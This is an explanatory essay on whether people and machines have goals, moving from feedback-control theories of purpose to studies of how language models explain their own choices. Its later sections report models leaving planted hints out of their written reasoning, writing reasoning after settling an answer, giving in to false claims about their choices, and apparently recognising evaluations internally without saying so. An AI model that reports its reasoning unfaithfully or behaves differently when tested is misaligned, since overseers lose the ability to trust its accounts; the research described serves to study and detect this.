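If a rat settles at three pellets a minute and each pellet takes four presses, it will press 12 times a minute. If each pellet takes eight presses instead, the rat should press 24 times a minute to get the same amount of food. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute to the original arrangement, the rat should slow down to eight presses a minute, and with three free pellets it should stop. Powers reports that animals behave like this, within limits.

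But the test measures success, and people often fail at what they are trying to do. The patient with the spilled water would fail the test, and so would someone who spends all night trying to fall asleep. Failing is therefore weak evidence that someone has no goal, even though passing is good evidence that they are controlling something.

### The thermostat passes too

If restoring a state is enough for having a goal, then thermostats and toilet cisterns have goals. A thermostat would pass Powers's test because it turns up the heating when we open a window. A toilet cistern would also pass. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, uses the cistern as its first example of feedback control. When someone flushes, the float drops and opens a valve, and the rising water lifts the float until the valve closes.

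Rosenblueth and colleagues would have accepted this. They described some machines as intrinsically purposeful, and thought the same broad classes of behaviour occur in machines and living things. Their view is consistent, but it means the homeostatic argument proves very little, because a sceptic could agree that people have goals in the sense that cisterns do and still think they have goals in no further sense.

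Powers gives a better answer. A thermostat gets its reference signal from whoever turns the dial, while processes inside a person's body set theirs. Nobody can turn a dial to make someone want their room at 25 degrees. This distinguishes people from ordinary thermostats, but less clearly than it did in 1978. Researchers can now make a mouse drink when it needs no water by shining light on its thirst neurons. This might change how much water the mouse's brain is aiming for, or it might only give the brain a false reading of how much water the mouse has.

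Another reply is that bodily regulation keeps the system itself going. A person who stopped eating would eventually die, whereas a thermostat does nothing to maintain itself by keeping a room warm. Some philosophers use this kind of self-maintenance to explain what it means for a body part to have a function. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping keeps the animal alive, and the animal keeps the heart alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) reports that such accounts have had a revival, while explicitly cybernetic ones have fallen out of favour. But because these are accounts of functions, they may explain why eating matters to a person in a way that heating doesn't matter to a thermostat without showing that the person is aiming at anything.

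The most important difference for the dispute is probably the range of means available. The thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. Someone who is cold can close the window, put on a jumper, ring the landlord or go to the library, and can think of a new method if these fail. This is a difference of degree with no obvious cut-off. Still, someone who rings the landlord must have some idea of what landlords do, and it is hard to see how the call could be part of keeping warm unless the caller expected it to help.

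### Looking for something that isn't there

In 1950, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the feedback account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that the account's definition of behaviour was so wide that a motionless object would be behaving if the things around it moved. His more serious objection in the debate that year was that people can look for things that don't exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that a system needs signals from its goal at some time to reach it, but the explorers who looked for the golden city of El Dorado can't have had any signals from it.

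Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to all or nearly all of their paper. *The Things We Do* quotes an example from their reply, in which a car steered by either a human driver or mechanical controls chases a man. The chase may seem to have the same purpose in both cases, since the car turns whenever the man does. But the example doesn't help with El Dorado, where the explorers had nothing to chase.

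Powers's account handles this case better. A control system compares what it senses with a reference signal, which exists even if the state it specifies never comes about. A thermostat set to 30 degrees in a draughty barn will keep the heating on all winter without the barn ever getting that warm. In the same way, the explorers could compare each valley they reached with an idea of a golden city and move on. But this answers Taylor only by giving up on defining purpose through outward behaviour, since it relies on something in the explorers' heads to make their journey a search for El Dorado.

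Nagel's marks run into a similar difficulty, which Tugby calls the problem of failure. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The fact that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared isn't enough to show that it is after a mouse, because it would also go after a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there in the hope of cream. The cat could also be waiting for a mouse even if it wouldn't chase one that appeared, for example because its owner would put down some salmon at that very moment and the cat would go for the salmon instead.

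If having a goal required persistence, people would have fewer goals than their kidneys do, because people sometimes give up. In another of Tugby's cases, someone sets out to unlock a door but would walk away if the lock looked too difficult. This person has little persistence, but has the goal of opening the door until they give up. Okasha similarly points out that people sometimes try another route to a goal, but sometimes change the goal or drop it.

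Okasha's preferred solution is that a goal-directed system contains an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. The representation needn't be conscious. On this view, a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched can have a goal even if the stream has dried up. Tugby doubts that very simple systems literally represent anything, and explores the idea that being goal-directed is a real property, like being fragile. A glass can be fragile even if somebody always catches it when it falls, and its fragility explains why it would break if they didn't.

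The hungry person at the fridge meets Okasha's condition fairly easily. They can picture last night's curry and will look on the shelf where they expect it to be. It is much less clear that anything in their body represents the weight their body tends to return to.

### Natural selection's purposes and the person's

Perhaps regulating the body is only a function, not a goal. The kidneys keep the blood at about 90% water because animals whose kidneys did this left more descendants, and someone can have excellent kidneys without knowing they exist. The sceptic could say the same of hunger. Natural selection gave people an appetite because it kept their ancestors alive. On this view, keeping people alive is the function of appetite, as turning screws is the function of a screwdriver, and it would be a mistake to call that function the person's own goal.

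But even a single behaviour can have a function that differs from its goal, as Okasha points out. Some plankton move up and down in the water over the day. If researchers change the light artificially, the plankton move in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant, which suggests that constant light is their goal, at least in the broad sense. But the behaviour probably spread because of a benefit that goes with the light level, such as avoiding predators. Researchers can therefore find a behaviour's goal by experiment without knowing its function.

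Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) makes a related point about people. Its title comes from a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued that organisms carry out inherited adaptations and don't aim at reproductive success, or fitness. Sugar and fat were scarce when human taste evolved, so liking them helped people survive. They are now cheap, but people like them just as much, even when eating them does harm. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* observes that if taste aimed at fitness, people who ate too much and got too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

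So we can't defend the respondent by saying that people must have the goal of surviving and reproducing because evolution shaped them to do so. People may still have goals, since someone who eats ice cream may want ice cream very much. The account in the blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine* seems about right. Evolution supplied the writer's hunger, but the writer had to work out that there was Swiss cheese in the fridge.

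### When is it literally true that something has a goal?

Okasha describes three settings in which people who study living things talk about goals, and asks whether what they say in each is literally true.

In the debate that Nagel took part in, biologists and philosophers used "goal-directed" for almost any process that reliably reaches an end point, such as a tadpole turning into a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg, or a body keeping its temperature steady. Okasha doubts that these processes form a natural kind, meaning a group that belongs together in nature and not just in our minds. Learning how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. Perhaps all that such cases share is that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. If they do belong together, Okasha thinks it will be because they have something similar inside them, and the best candidate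 is an inner representation of the end point.

Researchers who study animal minds use a stricter test, which is whether an animal acts because of states like beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks that animals sometimes literally do. Piping plovers, for example, pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and adjust the act to the predator's position and direction. Some behavior only looks planned. Portia spiders take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, but experiments show that they are following a simple rule about the horizontal lines they can see.

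Finally, evolutionary biologists often describe a whole animal as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. For example, they might say that worker bees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha regards this as a useful metaphor because most of an animal's traits work together. The metaphor fails when they don't, as when a parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and stay there, where a sheep may eat it. The climb benefits the fluke, so it makes no sense as part of what the ant is trying to do.

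The homeostatic argument is persuasive partly because it moves between these settings. People survive by keeping their bodies in balance, which is a fact about evolution. Their temperature returns to 37°C, which puts them in the same loose group as the tadpole. They also look for food because they want it and expect to find it, and only this third claim is about a goal in the strict sense. The evidence for it comes from changing what people want and watching what they do.

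The biologist David McFarland rejected even this claim. He went further than the sceptic on LessWrong, arguing that no human behaviour is really goal-directed and that natural selection has programmed people to believe it is. He seems to have thought this because he didn't believe in mental representations, since it was hard to see how they could fit with what we know about the brain. That difficulty is a poor reason to conclude that someone who goes back for their umbrella isn't trying to stay dry. It does give us a reason to find out how brains represent things, and many neuroscientists are doing so.

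### Shivering, fasting, cake and a good book

Someone waiting for a bus on a cold morning starts to shiver, then goes back to the house for a coat. The shivering, like sweating, is goal-directed only in the broad sense, and it continues regardless of what the person wants or knows. Fetching the coat does depend on what they want and know. They will turn back if the bus comes round the corner, and they won't go at all if they remember that the coat is at the dry cleaner's. Okasha notes that we can usually describe the goal of an animal's behaviour as the animal's own goal, but we can't do this with its internal processes. Here, we can say that the person wants a coat, but it would be odd to say that they want their muscles to contract rapidly.

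A hunger striker refuses the food their body needs, even when prison staff bring better meals or leave the plate in the cell overnight. Powers's test confirms that the striker is keeping the number of meals at zero, because they resist every attempt to change it. If the government gives in to their demands, they eat, which shows that fasting was a means to something else. In Powers's wider theory, some control systems set the reference signals of others, so a political aim could override hunger. The striker probably still feels hungry, so a person can pursue a goal with great determination even when it conflicts with a strong bodily urge.

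People who eat when they are full are also moving away from balance. Someone who has had plenty of dinner may turn down more potatoes but accept a slice of cake. They would probably refuse the cake if they learned it had been on the floor, which suggests that they want it for its taste and aren't eating out of habit. Someone who empties a bowl of crisps in front of the television without noticing is more likely to be eating out of habit.

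Someone reading a murder mystery at two in the morning, with 30 pages to go, may have resisted sleep for hours to find out who the murderer is. If the bulb fails, they find a torch, and if the last chapter has fallen out, they may buy another copy on their phone. If a friend texts them the murderer's name, they may well stop reading and go to sleep. Learning the name doesn't bring any bodily variable closer to its set point.

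The striker, the cake-eater and the reader all pursue things that upset their bodies' balance. These examples count against the homeostatic argument as a general account of goals, but they are better evidence than shivering for its conclusion that humans have goals.

### Can eating and sleeping explain the rest?

The respondent suggested that people do more complicated things so that they can eat and sleep. This seems meant to answer a sceptic who accepts that people pursue food, water, warmth and perhaps sleep, but insists that their reasons for careers, marriages and causes are made up afterwards.

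Some long-term goals grow out of bodily ones. A farmer who plants wheat in October isn't hungry for it yet, but expects to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked behaviour by how much prediction it requires. A cat chasing a mouse predicts the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought people might manage quite high orders of prediction. With enough foresight, people can plan years ahead to meet a need that returns every few hours, so the length of a plan is no objection to the respondent's view.

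Many plans continue after the bodily need has been met, which counts against the idea that bodily needs explain all our goals. Powers's rat should stop pressing once it gets all its food without having to. If people worked only to eat and sleep, they should stop once they had secure food and a bed, yet plenty of people with enough money for several lifetimes still work. Parents save for a child's education, which meets no bodily need of their own. These people might want status, company or their children's happiness, but those are further goals that hunger doesn't explain.

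In Powers's account, people can control anything they can sense, not only the state of their bodies but also how a room looks or whether a friend is still angry with them. But the evidence about hunger and thirst doesn't show that people have these other goals, and long-term goals are harder to test because it may take years to see how someone responds when things go wrong. Suppose a student says they want to be a doctor. If they fail the entrance exam, take it again, and then apply to medical schools abroad, they are behaving much like a thirsty person who finds the tap dry and looks for water elsewhere. If they switch to law after the first failure and say they only ever wanted to help people, they may have given up a goal they really had, or they may be making one up.

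## Do machines explain their own choices better or worse than people do?

A student who gives up on medicine and then says they only ever wanted to help people may be making that reason up. If made-up reasons count against people having goals, they should count against machines having goals too. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the obvious machines to test because they can give reasons when asked. A language model produces text by repeatedly calculating what should come next, so it "chooses" an option by producing its name. Researchers have given these models versions of several experiments that psychologists designed for people.

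### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices that nobody could predict from common sense. They invented 100 buyers, each choosing between two products of the same kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each buyer a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The buyer always took the option with the higher weighted total. Since the weights could be negative, Macbeth might prefer a small condo with low ceilings.

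The models learned from 50 of each buyer's choices but never saw the weights. The researchers had the models make 50 new choices for each buyer and used these to estimate the weights each model was using. The estimates were close to the random weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

Next, in separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in the weights.

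The models can't have relied on common knowledge, because the weights in the buyers' preferences were random. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't learned those preferences, the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also couldn't have used their earlier choices to answer, since those weren't in the conversation.

Further training made the reports more accurate. The researchers gave the models examples of correct reports for half the buyers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

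The improvement also extended to preferences the researchers hadn't taught. The models chose for 100 new buyers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and had to rely on whatever they already associated with each buyer. Training on the original buyers raised the correlations for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This second result is harder to interpret because common knowledge could help with the new buyers. A model that picks cereals according to what most people like could describe its weights fairly well by describing those common preferences, and training might have taught it to express them better as numbers. Plunkett and colleagues also tested only choices between options with several attributes, so we don't know whether the training would help a model explain other decisions, such as why it refused a request.

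### Comparing the models with people

Adam Morris, who led the study of how people choose homes and films, also worked on this one. The two studies have similar enough designs to be compared, though their results can't be placed on a single scale.

| | People choosing homes | Models choosing for invented buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Their own preferences | Random numbers, learned from examples |
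| Attributes per choice | 9 | 5 |
| Choices used to estimate the weights | 100 per person | 50 per buyer |
| Had they just made the choices? | Yes | No, they reported in a new conversation |
| Correlation without practice at reporting | 0.80 and 0.86 | 0.54 and 0.50 |
| Correlation after practice at reporting | Not tested | 0.74 and 0.75 |

Plunkett and colleagues knew in advance which weights they were trying to teach the models, while Morris and colleagues had to work out people's weights entirely from their choices. Knowing the intended weights made it much easier to rule out guessing. But Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could report the weights they actually used, and these had to be estimated because the models hadn't learned the intended weights perfectly. Errors in those estimates probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

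The correlations also measure different things. The figures for people average a separate correlation for each person, while those for the models pool 500 weights from all the buyers. The models had a harder task in one respect, because many of the people choosing homes only had to name a single attribute, and random weights rarely make one attribute so dominant.

People also had no practice at reporting their weights. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes teaching people to pay attention to what goes on in their minds, and then checking whether the weights they report match their choices better. Trained models come close to untrained people, but we can't tell from this which has more insight until someone gives both similar training.

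Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether their models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have made the models likely to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly, even if those descriptions didn't depend on how the models chose. Similarly, a child raised by tea drinkers may come to drink tea and to say "I'm a tea drinker", and might keep saying so for a while after switching to coffee. Researchers could test this by changing the weights a model uses to choose in some other way and checking whether its reports change too.

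### Naming the reason that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, then name the one attribute that had mattered most rather than give a full set of weights. Each drug was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. Freedman and Toni tested four kinds of model, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extra written reasoning.

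To work out what had driven the choices, they fitted a formula like the one for people choosing homes to each model's choices on 400 problems of each type. The difference between the two options' scores, which the formula turns into a probability in the same way, is

b + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is the weight of one level of that attribute. The term b allows for a general tendency to choose A, which always came first, much like the shoppers' tendency to choose the stockings on the right.

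For example, suppose b is zero and each level has a weight of 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on durability, and the drugs are equal on adherence. The contributions are 1.2, −0.9 and 1.0, which sum to 1.3, so the model has about a 79% chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most, so the model would be wrong if it named durability as its main reason instead of efficacy.

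On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the models named the attribute that contributed most, according to the formula, only 61.0% of the time. That is far better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four attributes at random, but it leaves many apparent mistakes.

Some of these are hardly mistakes. In the example, durability matters almost as much as efficacy, so a model that names durability is only slightly wrong. Freedman and Toni found that the models named an attribute other than the formula's top one 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, but only 11% of the time in the quarter where one attribute was furthest ahead. People likewise notice swapped faces less often when the two faces are similarly attractive.

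The formula could also be wrong about what drove a choice, so Freedman and Toni tested it. In 314 cases where a model and the formula disagreed, they removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would probably have changed anyway, since the models didn't always give the same answer to the same problem. But the gap suggests that the models were often wrong about what mattered most, even though the attribute they named usually mattered to some extent.

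When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases. This doesn't by itself set them apart from the shoppers, who chose by position, which was also irrelevant, and didn't name it either. The formula suggests that the irrelevant attribute rarely drove the models' choices, so they rarely had reason to name it.

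Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The top-scoring attribute matched the formula 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reasons the models gave when they chose. In a similar comparison in Morris's study, observers did worse than the people whose choices they were explaining, but making the choice seems to have given the models no advantage. The tests aren't quite the same, though, because Morris's observers were other people, while each model was commenting on a problem it would probably have decided in much the same way.

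### Catching a swap by rereading

A choice blindness test is harsher, because the experimenter treats someone as having made a choice they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran one on people and models, using a task that AI companies rely on to train chatbots. Fifty people read pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one in each. Four times per person, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page and asked them to justify choosing it.

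People missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One of them had picked an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed a garbled answer that described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and the person praised it as specific and accurate. But some people who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really picked, so they seem to have remembered something of it. Nine people who hadn't reported any swaps described the trick when a questionnaire asked about it afterwards.

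Wu then gave 200 pairs of answers to each of fifteen models. After a model picked one answer and explained why, the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear after the false claim.

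On these figures, most of the models look much better than people at knowing what they chose. But a chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again each time it replies, including its own earlier messages, so it can catch the false claim just by comparing two pieces of text. A stranger with a copy of the conversation could do the same. A man who had written down "I picked the dark-haired woman" would also notice if the experimenter gave him a photograph of a blonde, even if he had no memory of choosing. Self-knowledge requires more, such as being able to say what one chose, or why, when the answer isn't there to read.

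Wu tested how much the models depended on the text by having them first state their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5% when it could reread its reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models caught nearly all the false claims either way, and Wu attributes this to their rereading the original answers. They could also have read the label "B", which was still in the conversation.

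DeepSeek-R1's failure is therefore odd, because the label was there for it too. It may have been going along with the experimenter, as many people in choice blindness experiments seem to do. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's answer but pushed it to change its mind, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. So whether a model accepts or catches a false claim about its choice isn't good evidence of whether it has self-knowledge.

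### Reasons written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These reasons can't be rationalisations in the simplest sense, since they come before the answer. Writing them out also seemed to help some models in Freedman and Toni's study. In three of the four kinds of model, the reasoning version more often named the attribute that mattered most, whatever it was choosing between. Ministral's reasoning version did so less often, but it was also a separately trained model whose choices were harder to predict.

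A reason given before an answer can still be misleading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues that resemble the stockings experiment. The researchers slipped a hint into a question and found that models often gave the answer it suggested without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should rely on written reasoning to explain a model's answer without checking it some other way, though they still think it is useful for communicating with models and monitoring them.

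Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out without being false. A model makes a huge number of calculations at once, so any account of them in a few sentences has to omit a lot. Some models' reasoning passed other tests of faithfulness in more than half of the cases where it had failed the hint test. Letting models use more computation to answer raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. A hint that a model didn't mention could still affect the answer by changing what the model wrote in its reasoning.

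This is a fair point about people too, such as the students who said they named Tide because their mother used it. But an omission can matter. If someone recommends a restaurant for its fish without mentioning that their brother owns it, the fish may well be good, but they have left out something important.

A model may also settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasons. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. The models often seemed to have settled on an answer before their written reasoning reached it, so a reader would think they were still working the problem out. The models were fairly small, and the method only estimates when each one had settled.

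These later steps are close to what the sceptic on LessWrong described, a story that comes after the matter is settled. They needn't be false, since a mathematician who sees the answer at once can still write out a correct proof. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also mentions evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Nobody needs to write anything down to prefer one pair of stockings to another, but most people need to write down the steps to multiply 487 by 362, and those steps are a good record of how they got the result.

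Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, its explanation of the answer may leave this out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models' explanations mention the influence of reasoning in their own text.

### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warns in a December note, *Interpretability team priorities update*, that capable models increasingly work things out without writing them down. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into methods that examine a model's internal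 activity directly.

One such method, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), turns that activity into ordinary sentences. Between reading a text and producing a reply, a model computes long lists of numbers, known as activations. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe a list in words and another copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the better the description scores. This is a bit like describing a photograph over the phone to someone who draws it, then judging the description by how closely the drawing matches the photograph.

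Anthropic used this method to check whether Claude recognised when researchers were testing it. The descriptions suggested that it did on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. In another test, of whether Claude would do something destructive such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned being tested. In ordinary conversations with users, it was below 1%.

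If these descriptions are right, Claude's written reasoning left out something that might have affected what it did. But the descriptions can be wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can catch that mistake by looking at the text, but a description of what a model was working out is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means.

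The descriptions come from a separate copy of the model with special training, so they aren't the model's own account of itself. They are useful because researchers can compare the model's account with them. Psychologists would like the same for people, but they mostly have to infer why someone chose a home from the homes that person chose.

### A good explanation doesn't require a goal

The tasks used to test people and language models differ too much to show which explains its choices better overall. Both can report with some accuracy how they weigh the attributes of their options, and both leave out influences that experimenters have planted. So anyone who thinks false explanations show that either one has no goals must say the same of the other.

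How well something explains its choices doesn't show whether it has goals. GPT-4o gave a fairly accurate account of what Macbeth looks for in a condo, but that is no reason to think GPT-4o wanted one. A thermostat can display its set point perfectly, and that is no reason to think it wants anything either. A thirsty dog walking to a pond wants water, even though it can't tell anyone so.

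## Which machines have goals, if they are judged as people are?

We can tell that a dog wants water without asking it, because assuming it does lets us predict that it will try the pond when its bowl is empty. Ronny Fernandez, whose post started the exchange between the sceptic and the respondent, proposed judging everything this way, so that a system has a goal if the best way to predict what it will do is to treat it as pursuing one.

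### Predicting with and without goals

Fernandez gave "best" two meanings. One is easiest for the person making the prediction. Someone playing a chess program could in principle find its next move by working through its code on paper, but they will do much better by asking what they would do in its place if they wanted to win.

The other meaning is "shortest". Suppose we need a computer program that predicts what a robot will do. If the robot only twitches, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is enough. A program that modelled the world and worked out which movements best served some goal would be longer and no more accurate, so by this meaning the robot has no goal.

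Shah objected that many people without technical training have no better way to predict their laptops than to treat them as having aims. Some of Shah's relatives do this, but Shah doesn't think they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. If the "best" way to predict a laptop means the easiest, the laptop has a goal when its owner predicts it but not when the engineer who repairs it does.

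The objection is weaker if "best" means shortest. A program that predicts that the laptop will freeze when its memory is full is more accurate than one that predicts it will freeze out of spite, whether or not the relatives could write it. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because we can always add a translator from one language to another. The translator's length matters little for a person, whose behaviour over a year would take a very long program to predict, but it could determine whether a thermostat counts as having goals, because a line or two is enough to predict what a thermostat does.

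In practice, we can only compare the programs we have thought of, because no general method finds the shortest one. One commenter also pointed out that to check whether a goal gives the best predictions, we have to work out what the system will do, which may already tell us what we wanted to find out.

### How many bits is a goal worth?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better than chance the best-fitting goal predicts a system's choices.

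In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes left or right. If getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1, the goal predicts that

P(goes to the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β))

Morris and colleagues fitted a similar formula to people's choices of homes, and β again measures how reliably the chooser follows its preferences. A "maximum entropy" prediction is as random as possible for a mouse that gets the cheese that often, so it assumes nothing else about the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues use whichever β fits best, so a clumsy mouse can still count as wanting cheese.

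The score for each choice is

log₂(probability that the goal gave to this choice) − log₂(probability of this choice by chance)

and we average it over many choices. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 75% of the time. The best β is then about 0.55, which makes the formula predict 75% too. Each time the mouse goes to the cheese, it scores log₂(0.75) − log₂(0.5), or about 0.585. Each time it doesn't, it scores log₂(0.25) − log₂(0.5), or −1. The average is

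0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.19 bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score per choice |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| 75% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 25% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

If a mouse makes the right choice three times out of four, a single choice is only weak evidence that it wants cheese, but the evidence adds up. After 20 choices it totals about 3.8 bits, which means that the mouse's choices would typically be about 14 times as likely if it wanted cheese this much as if it moved at random.

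A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues argue that such a consistent result is unlikely to be an accident, but say that anyone who dislikes this scoring can add a minus sign for avoidance. The scoring seems reasonable, since a person who leaves every party when their ex arrives is clearly trying to avoid them.

They also tried the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small windy grid without ending up on a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agents act at random more often. It also fell when they made the goal area bigger, even though the agents still acted perfectly. A bigger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, finding dinner in a strange town at midnight is better evidence that someone wants to eat than finding it in a full fridge.

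On this measure, a thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm scores a full bit each time, just like the perfect mouse. It does less well by Fernandez's standard, because "it heats the room below 20 degrees" is as short as "it wants the room to be 20 degrees" and predicts the same things. People can score many more bits than a thermostat because they choose between more options. Someone who reliably picks the one road out of 16 that leads home scores 4 bits, and a paperclip maximiser, choosing among all the ways of rearranging the universe, would score far more.

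The score depends heavily on what we think the goal might be about. If it can be about the system's own actions, then anything that acts predictably gets the maximum score, including a robot with a fixed routine of twitches. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about something else, such as who ends up with the cheese. But a mouse that is looking for somewhere warm will get a misleadingly low score if we record only what happens to the cheese. They therefore treat a high score as evidence of a goal, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

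### What the system believes

To predict what something will do, we need to know what it believes as well as what it wants. Someone who walks past a bakery may not want bread, or may think the bakery is shut.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about how much behaviour can reveal. Suppose we know what an agent wants, and it does nearly as well as possible however we rearrange the causes and effects around it. Then we can work out from its choices what it takes to cause what. (A thermostat isn't an agent of this kind, since it can't cope with being rewired.)

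For example, suppose a medical program chooses between two treatments. Treatment A can cure only patients with a certain hidden condition, and treatment B only patients without it. We vary how common the condition is, tell the program each time, and find that it switches from B to A when more than 40% of patients have it. At that point the two treatments must look equally good to the program, so

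0.4 × (A's cure rate) = 0.6 × (B's cure rate)

and the program must be treating A as 1.5 times as effective as B.

This works only if we are right that the program is trying to cure as many patients as possible. If it is also trying to save money and A is expensive, it will switch to A later, and we will underestimate how effective it believes A is. Levine points out that nobody can recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions.

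Psychologists have the same problem with people. For example, people who seemed to be acting out of habit may have been saving a snack for later. Asking people can help, though they are sometimes wrong about their reasons.

### Can anyone measure this objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score like the one for the mouse measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

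In some of their examples, the measure can't detect a goal. A mouse that searches a grid containing no cheese scores zero, as a stone would, and so does a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns. These gaps are real, and they resemble the problem El Dorado posed for the feedback account of purpose. But a researcher can test whether the mouse is looking for cheese by putting some in the grid.

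Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice racing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. With more possible decisions, the calculation soon becomes too long to carry out. This may make the measure useless in a crowded office or on a busy server, but many real things are hard to calculate, such as next month's weather. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves grant that failing to measure something doesn't show that it isn't there.

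Their best objection is that no set of observations will ever identify a single goal. The mouse might be after cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might or might not settle for mozzarella, or bother to fetch cheese that it couldn't eat until tomorrow. We can test any of these possibilities, but we can always think of another.

People's goals can be vague too. Someone at the fridge may want milk, that particular milk, or just something to put in their tea, and may not have decided which. We would normally still say they have a goal. This vagueness is a good reason to doubt that anyone can measure a goal exactly, but not a reason to treat machines differently from people.

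Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system helps reveal its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal using different machinery, and a goal can depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. To test whether goals leave a recognisable trace, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned, but the program did no better than guessing.

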